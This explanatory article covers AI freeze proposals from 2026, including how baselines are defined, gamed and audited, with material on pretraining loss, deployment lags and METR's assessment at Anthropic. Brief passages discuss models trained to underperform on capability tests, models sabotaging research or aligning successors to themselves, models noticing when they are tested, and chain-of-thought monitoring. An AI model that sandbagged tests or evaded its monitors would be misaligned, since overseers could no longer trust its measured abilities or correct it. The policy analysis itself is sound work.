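# Setting and gaming the baseline in proposed freezes on AI capability

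## What a freeze has to define

An AI freeze is an agreement to hold some measured quantity in AI development, such as the ability of the best models or the number of chips, at or below a fixed level. No such agreement is in force. During 2026, people in the industry mostly asked for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing AI development. A freeze is pacing that reduces growth in the measured quantity to zero. Holding a quantity at its present level requires first deciding what that level is. The recorded level is the baseline, and the companies and governments that would live under a freeze have good reason to care where it is set.

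On 28 July 2026 staff at the frontier labs, the handful of companies that build the most capable models, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among them. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. They went to the government because any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei (2026) called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each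 company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination between governments worldwide. By 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

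Writers on pacing have not agreed on what a freeze would hold fixed. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took the letter's phrase to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) offered a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has walked OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that getting all the developers to agree will be harder than pacing itself. On 2 December, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still opened by asking what it means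 to pace the frontier.

### Compute, chips and training

Compute is the processing that computer chips do, or their capacity to do it. Engineers measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run's compute is its total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that has become the usual one for comparisons, does roughly 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers usual in training. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would therefore need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and real runs fall well short of full speed.

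H100-equivalents measure a chip's capacity as a multiple of one H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Someone still has to choose which speed to compare, because a newer chip may be faster than the H100 by one factor at arithmetic and by another at moving data.

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous collection of writing. Pretraining loss is its average error at this task on text it has not seen, and lower is better. For each piece of text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Some writers call the loss log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of another measure, perplexity,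 which is 4 in this example. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for high-scoring outputs. Models learn to solve science problems and write code in this stage, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab could hold its loss constant and still improve its models.

Running a finished model is called inference. Companies split their compute between inference for customers, safety research, and capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. To compare finished models, testers often combine results from many tests into one score, called a capability index. The research group Epoch AI publishes a widely used one.

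The last term is overhang, meaning unused chips, methods or models that allow a fast catch-up once a limit ends. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) worries most about an overhang of methods. If regulators delay training runs while researchers keep finding better methods, the methods accumulate, and progress may come in a burst when the runs resume. Other parties could also steal the methods in the meantime.

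### Five choices

Anyone drafting a freeze has to decide what unit to measure, on what date to measure it, which counting rule to apply, whose data to use, and how to treat work in progress.

Most of the attention goes to the unit, meaning what the freeze limits. Lifland and colleagues list four things that US regulation could limit: gains in capability, the shares of compute that go to customers and to safety work, the age of the models that a company uses for its own AI research, and risk itself, with a figure such as less than 1% existential risk per month. They regard the first three as imperfect proxies for the fourth. But assessing risk takes judgement, and they concede that a risk threshold would hold up worse under a malicious or incompetent government. Most candidate units involve a similar tradeoff between being easy to measure and tracking risk closely. Training compute, which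 a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cap, is a plain number, but better methods let a lab get more from the same amount of compute. American and Soviet negotiators in the SALT arms talks settled on missile launchers in large part because satellites could see them.

The reference date is the past or future day or period whose figures set the baseline. A single day is easy to prepare for, while an average over a longer period dilutes a last-minute push. A lab that doubles its figure in the final month of a two-year period raises its average by only about 4%. The choice of date can also put labs that held back earlier at a disadvantage. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve its security and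 alignment work first. If a freeze let each lab keep the best model it had on 31 December 2026, waiting would put Anthropic at a disadvantage to a rival that had pressed ahead.

A counting rule defines what counts as one unit, which is hard to settle for idle chips and for research with more than one purpose. Chips in a warehouse could count in full or not at all. One experiment can serve both safety and capability. Lifland and colleagues avoid having to judge its purpose by counting compute towards a company's safety minimum if the company publishes all the code and outputs from it, with limited exceptions. A lab has little reason to publish work that would put it ahead. Use by customers and use by staff can also be hard to separate. Lifland points out that a model a company has deployed externally could do AI research there, and the company could then bring the results back in-house.

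The companies hold nearly all the relevant figures, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that labs rarely share data such as loss curves. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own figures within two weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026, each on its own authority. Lifland proposes that companies report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors check the reports. The auditors would need to establish that the compute they can see is used as reported and that no other compute is hidden from them, since a company could cheat on either. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access like that of employees, so they would be better placed than visiting auditors to notice both kinds of cheating. He cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The government or outside testers could measure capability themselves, and Lifland and colleagues suggest including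 some private tests that companies cannot train for.

A freeze also has to define whether unfinished work counts toward the baseline. On the baseline date, a lab may have a pretrained model partway through reinforcement learning, chips it has paid for but not received, and a data centre without power. If unfinished work does not count, a lab in the middle of a project loses it, so labs hurry to finish before the date. If it does count, the cheapest way to raise a baseline is to start more projects, since signing an order costs much less than running a data centre. Drafters can require a certain amount of spending or construction before an item counts, but the argument would then be about that threshold.

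Software adds another difficulty because a model has no obvious moment of completion. Lifland and colleagues would let companies use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Both waiting periods need a starting point, but a developer can always give a "finished" model another round of reinforcement learning. A lab that wanted the wait to start early could declare the model finished and call any further training an update.

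### High figures and low figures

Whether a party gains by making its recorded figure higher or lower depends on what the drafters do with the figure afterwards.

Under an entitlement baseline, each party keeps what it had on the reference date, so a larger recorded holding brings a larger allowance. Suppose two labs hold 50 units each, and regulators plan to divide a fixed total of 100 in proportion to recorded holdings. If one lab adds ten units before the count, it has 60 of 110 and receives an allowance of about 54.5, while the other, which added nothing, receives about 45.5. Fishing quotas based on catch history work this way, as do rules that cut everyone by the same percentage from their own starting point and grandfathering, which lets existing items or users continue under a new limit.

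A common ceiling is one limit for all. Here a recorded figure earns nothing, and it can do harm by showing that a party is close to the limit or over it. A lab with 60 units under a ceiling of 50 has to give up ten or hide them. With a ceiling on capability, the equivalent would be a model that does worse on the official tests than it could, or a lab that leaves its strongest internal model out of the report. (Pretraining loss runs the other way round, so a lab that wanted to look weak would report a *higher* loss.)

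The two designs can mix over time. If negotiators intend to set a common ceiling at the leading lab's level, the leader gains by looking strong until they fix the number, because a high ceiling does not constrain it, and by looking weak afterwards. A lab far behind cares more about the leader's figure than its own, and wants the leader's to be low.

Verification helps with some of these problems more than others. An auditor with enough access can catch a lab that hides units or rigs tests, because both involve false reports. But if a lab buys ten more units before the count, its report is accurate and the auditor will confirm it, even though the agreement has caused an increase in what it was meant to freeze. An entitlement baseline therefore needs a remedy other than inspection, and the obvious candidate is the choice of date.

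### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rack of chips costs a lab 100 to build and returns 90 over its life in ordinary use. No lab would build one, because it would lose 10. Now suppose a freeze may come that lets each lab keep the racks it has on a future reference date but add no more. Under that freeze, an existing rack would return 40 more, because customers would still want compute and no one could supply new racks. If *p* is the lab's estimate of the chance that such a freeze arrives and counts this rack, the expected return is 90 + 40*p*, which exceeds the cost of 100 when *p* is above 25%.

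| Lab's estimate of the chance of a freeze | Expected return on the rack | Expected gain after the cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | −10 |
| 10% | 94 | −6 |
| 25% | 100 | 0 |
| 40% | 106 | +6 |
| 60% | 114 | +14 |

A lab that sees a 40% chance of a freeze builds an extra rack to raise its baseline. If the talks then collapse, the rack is still there, so an agreement that never comes into force can leave more racks than if there had been no talks.

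The size of the effect depends on how many racks were nearly profitable without a freeze. The lab builds when *p* exceeds the ordinary loss divided by the premium. A rack that returned 98 would need only a 5% chance of a freeze, while one that returned 55 would never be worth building, since its loss of 45 is more than the whole premium. Racks that return more than 100 get built anyway, and a lab that is already buying every chip it can obtain cannot build more in anticipation of a freeze. The premium may also shrink, because it comes from scarcity. If every lab rushes to build, existing racks might be worth only 15 more, which raises the threshold for a rack that returns 90 to 67%. I would not count on a smaller premium to discourage building where regulators share out a fixed total by recorded holdings, because a lab that stays out of the rush loses allowance to those that join it.

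A reference date in the past removes the gain. If the count uses holdings from last January, a rack that the lab builds today earns no premium however likely the freeze is, and its expected return is at most 90. The expected return is lower if the lab may not run racks beyond its recorded level. For example, if a surplus rack returns only 30 under a freeze, its expected return is 90 − 60*p*, or 75 at a 25% chance of a freeze, so the prospect of a freeze discourages building.

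A past date works only if labs believe it will hold. Companies that built in good faith after last January will ask for a later one, and negotiators who need their signatures may agree. If a lab thinks a freeze is 60% likely and sees an even chance that the date will move late enough to cover new racks, its chance of collecting the premium is 30%. Building is then profitable again, at least where surplus racks can keep running. A past date also requires records from that date. If nobody outside the companies kept any, the drafters must accept figures that the companies compile after learning how they will be used.

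Labs keep building longest when the expected date of the count is repeatedly postponed. Suppose negotiators announce a count for 1 January, and four labs, each able to add ten racks a quarter, put the chance of a freeze at 40%. They build until the end of December and stop if the count goes ahead. If the negotiators postpone it to April and the labs still put the chance at 40%, building is still worthwhile, so they continue for another quarter. After three such postponements, the four labs have added 120 racks beyond what they held on the original date, and the eventual freeze, if it comes, protects all of them. The labs stop early only if the delays lower their estimate below 25%.

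## Freezing at a named model or capability level

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known attempt to set a baseline for AI named a product. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They wanted labs to use the pause to agree on safety protocols that independent experts would audit.

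The letter made clear that the pause covered only training, so labs could keep running the models they had. The pause applied to every lab, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. But the letter gave no way to compare a system's power with GPT-4's. Labs could not use training compute for the comparison because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld that figure, along with the model's size. GPT-4's test scores were public, but a lab could learn a new model's scores only by training it, which the letter asked labs not to do. The letter also encouraged labs to make existing systems more accurate and reliable, but did not say when an improved GPT-4 would count as more powerful than the original.

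No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said at an MIT event in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, which was consistent with the letter's wording. He also said that the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues. By November he was telling the Financial Times that work on GPT-5 had begun. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own tests, so Musk had arguably kept to the letter he signed, because a ceiling at the leader's level leaves other developers free to catch up.

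Google's technical report on Gemini, published that December, showed how much the missing definition mattered. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, whether Google had trained a system more powerful than GPT-4 depended on how the testers asked the questions. With five worked examples before each question, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. When the models instead drafted 32 reasoned answers and gave the majority answer if enough of them agreed, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% and GPT-4 scored 87.3%.

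GPT-4 is now far behind current models, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. Developers have matched its scores on many tests with much smaller models, so a limit on giant training runs would not have held capability at GPT-4's level for long. The letter that lab staff signed in July 2026 did not name a model or capability level.

### Freezes and lags on AI research

The 2026 proposals mostly restrict how labs use their models, particularly for AI research. Their supporters fear that AI could build better AI faster than people can check the results. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, define two such restrictions. A deployment freeze bars labs from using models above a chosen capability level for AI research. A deployment lag lets them use only models that are at least a set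 number of months old for that research, or models no more capable than the ones they had that many months ago. Labs could keep training better models under either rule.

The baseline stays put under a freeze and moves under a lag. Suppose a lab's best model stands at 100 on some index and gains 2 points a month. After a year the best model is at 124. Under a freeze at 100, the lab's researchers are still working with a model at 100, while under a three-month lag they have one at 118. If progress runs at 4 points a month instead, the best model reaches 148, and the lag allows 136. The lag now costs the researchers 12 points where it used to cost 6. (The example leaves out the feedback that the rules are meant to weaken, since a lab with worse research tools would also progress more slowly.)

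Lifland and colleagues count this as a merit. Anyone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development should expect a lag to have little downside, and so has less reason to oppose it. They modelled a nine-month lag and found that progress was faster at low capability levels, and slower at high ones, than under rules reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work. The simplest version of the lag also requires no testing by the auditor, because the rule is based on a model's age.

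Lifland and Dean compared lags and freezes with a cap on the share of compute that may go to capabilities research. They rated the cap as about equal or slightly better, but said they might change their minds. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because the cap slows a lab immediately while the lag or freeze brings long-term and structural benefits. Lifland and colleagues had described two such benefits of a lag in August. It delays the point at which models can sabotage AI research or align their successors to themselves, and it means the public probably gets each model before the developer's own researchers may use it, which gives society more time to respond. Lifland and Dean think the policies are close enough in merit that advocates should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

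Lifland and Dean wrote their comparison in response to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger had argued for blocking internal deployment rather than moving compute away from capabilities research. He was mostly considering a regime based on risk assessment, while Lifland and Dean judged each policy on its own, which explains some of their disagreement. If assessors decide what is safe enough, internal deployment is a natural point to stop a model, because they can examine it before staff use it. The percentage of compute going to capabilities research gives them no information about any particular model. But Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press assessors to find the models safe, and think it is difficult to build an institution that withstands such pressure.

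Drafters would also have to say whose use the freeze covers. Lifland and Dean distinguish rules on internal use from uniform rules that cover external use too. If a rule covered only internal use, a rival could buy access to a new model and use it for research while the developer's own staff had to wait, unless the developer's terms of service prevented it.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's second essay proposes a waiting period that amounts to a lag. He describes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models, as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He would draw the line by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to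 improve future ones. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially.

Lifland (2026) responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcoming the proposal but wanting a longer wait. The AI Futures Project's model projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has also done, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. These are medians of very wide distributions. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on research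 compute would cause a delay of roughly a year.

Lifland's projection generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so regulators would have to decide what to compare them with. If "significantly" means five points on an index and regulators compare each model with its predecessor, a lab whose models each gain three points never has to wait.

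A rule proposed by the LessWrong user annawang (2026) in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* closes this gap by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. In the example, the second new model is six points above that one, so it has to wait. The rule also doesn't require anyone to decide when a model is finished. Developers would send an auditor a hash of every checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change at all. Nobody could use a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after its hash was filed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A lab that trained a model further would have to file a new hash and wait again, so it would gain nothing by calling the extra training an update.

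Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered also blocking training of the next checkpoint but decided against it, partly because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing and research methods would pile up in the meantime. The drawback is that a lab filing a hash every day would always have a model only 10 days behind its newest one.

An auditor cannot tell from fingerprints and dates which model is running on a cluster they have never seen. Lifland therefore argues that even a delay on internal deployment needs audited records of how a company uses its compute.

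### Measuring the level

A freeze at a capability level, unlike a lag based on age, needs a score. Epoch AI's capability index gives each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, gives each model a capability *C*, and fits all of them so that a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

In Epoch AI's capability index, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. This formula lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests. As a model's capability rises, its expected score approaches 100% but never reaches it. A perfect score is therefore compatible with any sufficiently high capability, and the index needs harder tests to place the model. A freeze would need a supply of tests that the best models still fail.

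Scores also depend on the software around the model, which presents the task, stores the model's notes, supplies tools and limits the number of attempts. For example, a hypothetical model A might solve 70% of the puzzles in a test on the standard setup, while model B solves 75%. On a setup that A's developer has adapted for it, A might solve 95%.

Suppose a freeze barred labs from doing AI research with any model that scored above 80% on this test. On the standard setup, both models would be under the limit, and B would look stronger. On the adapted setup, A would be over the limit, even though its weights could be the same in both tests.

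The effort spent on each question has a similar influence. Developers can let a model reason for longer, or run it many times and select the best attempt, and either costs more. Epoch AI points out that what a model can do in use also depends heavily on tools such as coding environments and web search. So a model could be under a ceiling on the reference date and over it six months later because someone wrote better tools for it.

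Drafters could require one fixed test setup, which makes companies' scores comparable but understates the ability of a model that works better with a different setup. Or they could record the best score that anyone obtains. That score is closer to what the model can do, but it depends on how hard people try, and a developer has little reason to try hard if a high score would get its model banned. Giving outside testers the time and access to build their own setups would partly address this problem.

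Lifland and colleagues also describe a stopgap that avoids measuring the level. The government could order companies to spend all their compute on serving customers until it has a more sustainable arrangement ready. Companies would train nothing, so capability would stay roughly where it was. The order would also halt safety research, and it leaves open who may use the models for AI research in the meantime.

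### Finishing early and holding back

Whether a lab would prefer its score to be too high or too low depends on the rule and on whether the drafters have settled the level.

| Rule | What helps a lab | How it could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab may keep using its own best model | A high score | Finish a model before the date, and test it with the most favourable setup |
| All labs may use models up to the leader's level | For the leader, a high score until the drafters set the level | Bring its strongest internal model into the count |
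| A fixed level that drafters chose in advance | A low score | Test with a plain setup, or make the model underperform |
| Models must be a certain age | An early date | Save and register many checkpoints as soon as possible |

A lab could easily finish a model early, because reinforcement learning can stop at almost any point and resume later. If it expected the baseline to be measured on 1 January, it could stop in December, record the score and have a usable model. The score would probably be lower than the one it could have reached by March, but it would count. Safety testing would probably suffer, since it comes at the end of development.

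Drafters must decide whether to count unreleased models, and either choice favours some labs over others. If they set a common level from public models, a lab with a stronger internal model can no longer use it for research unless it releases the model before the cutoff date, so the freeze could bring a release forward. If they count internal models, the leading lab has a reason to present its best one, and labs that are behind have more room to improve.

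Once the level is fixed, companies have a reason to hide capability. Lifland and colleagues expect that some companies might train models to do badly on tests of AI research, but think auditors could probably detect it. They suggest fine-tuning the model on research tasks, which should bring out any ability it already has, and using automated auditors to search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to underperform. These methods require access to the model and the records. A company could also get a lower score by testing the model with a plain setup, which is harder to call cheating because the score is accurate for that setup.

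### What METR could establish at Anthropic

The best available evidence on how well an outsider can measure a lab's progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff, whom Anthropic did not pay, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the scores of unreleased models.

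METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's own capability index, the estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

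Much of the spread comes from which models are counted. Adding other developers' models to the data lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He grants that with public models alone, one could have argued for a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change in the rate.

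METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the material.

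This difficulty would be worse in a freeze between companies. Anthropic's rivals have the strongest interest in checking its baseline, but they are the readers Anthropic was protecting the evidence from, so they would have to accept the evaluator's word. Two governments that distrusted each other would also have to agree on an evaluator.

The assessment also shows how a company might describe a figure close to a threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but short of a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two"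 would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but omitted Anthropic's uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

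The share of the acceleration due to AI is less certain still, and it matters for the choice between a deployment freeze and a compute cap. METR guesses about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips too. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, counting AI's work as labour. If AI doubles the labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times. If compute doubles too, progress doubles. Allowing for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% and concludes that regulators should restrict research compute. If METR's 80% is closer to the truth, keeping the newest models out of research would remove more of the speed-up.

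## Limits on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some problems with capability scores. A lab measures it by having a pretrained model predict a fixed text, so nobody has to decide how many attempts the model gets or what software surrounds it. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on this measure.

### Computing the loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program known as a tokenizer cuts the text into them. If a text has *n* tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the loss is

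*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To score the last word, the tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.30. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, which here is 10, so the model did as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time.

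OpenAI's published losses are much lower than that, partly because it measures them on computer code, which is full of brackets, repeated names and fixed phrases. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1.

Pretraining loss is averaged over tokens, so the tokenizer changes it even when the model's predictions are equally good. Suppose the negative log probabilities for a 5,000-character passage add up to 900. The loss is 0.90 if the tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.72 if it splits it into 1,250. That difference is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the OpenAI models that began solving open mathematics problems. Testers can remove most of the effect by dividing by characters instead of tokens, which gives 0.18 in both cases.

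OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the change. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they were, because the newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce fewer tokens.

Loss also depends on the test text. A model that has read a lot of code will predict code better than a similarly capable model that has read mostly prose. O'Shei (2026) rejects loss as a threshold in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, citing this problem along with tokenizer design and vocabulary size. He prefers checkpoints that test what models do in isolated environments, because nobody can tell from a loss figure how an agent will behave once it has access to other software.

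### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki thinks of a language model as a text compressor, because the better it predicts the next token, the fewer bits it takes to store the text. At a loss of 0.99, a token takes about 1.4 bits, and at 0.76, about 1.1. He believes that new and surprising capabilities come mainly from progress on compression, and that other techniques mostly make use of the intelligence it produces.

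OpenAI has tracked the score since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). The curve Pachocki published on 22 November starts at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and falls to 0.91 for GPT-4. It then barely moves for almost three years, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. The steady decline resumes with GPT-5.3, and the curve ends with an unreleased model from November 2026. OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematics problems at about 0.76.

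The flat stretch makes it harder to use loss as a measure of capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, in the middle of that stretch. The acceleration roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve the same way and attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after the pretraining stage. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and OpenAI admits that its held-out test text is small.

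Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be and says labs may not be testing for them today. Over the same range, he expects current methods of checking alignment to keep getting worse and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Drafters would therefore have to pick a limit without knowing which capabilities models would gain past it.

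In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki calls for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The first limit would lead to a series of later ones. Pachocki also wants labs to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack one another's safety cases, by the time anyone first uses them.

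He acknowledged four weaknesses. Losses are hard to compare across labs. A given loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, so a lab that crossed a limit would not know how to respond. Pretraining loss also does not measure progress made after pretraining. Finally, some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, and nobody knows how far loss can fall below 0.7.

Sam Altman, who had backed Pachocki at once, returned to the subject with Greg Brockman on 30 November. They defined the limits by how far AI may exceed human ability, and would let labs pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Loss alone cannot show whether a model has reached such a limit, because it does not compare models with people. Drafters would need other tests to work out which loss corresponds to each limit.

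Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause would have hurt OpenAI again under an entitlement baseline that let each lab keep its lowest loss as of a date that autumn. If every lab had the same limit, OpenAI would have lost only the time it spent paused. The Rupture Brief points out that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

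### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December with his company's figures. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The curve he published runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, noted that the November model had a much lower loss and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

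Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan said that readers could compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Comparing slopes also requires some care if the tokenizers differ. In the earlier example, a model that reduced the total from 900 to 810 would lower its loss by 0.09 with the first tokenizer and by 0.072 with the second, though the improvement is 10% in both cases.

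Kaplan's main objection was that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. An online reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes how Anthropic built the index from Epoch AI's code, adding its own tests. It covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly internal. Few results link the two sets, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. The Japanese news site oaoage (2026), in *Anthropic の研究*, tabulated Kaplan's examples:

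| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points although their losses are almost identical. But Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, and they come from the period when labs first applied reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. They show that loss can miss large differences in capability, but not how much it misses in an ordinary year.

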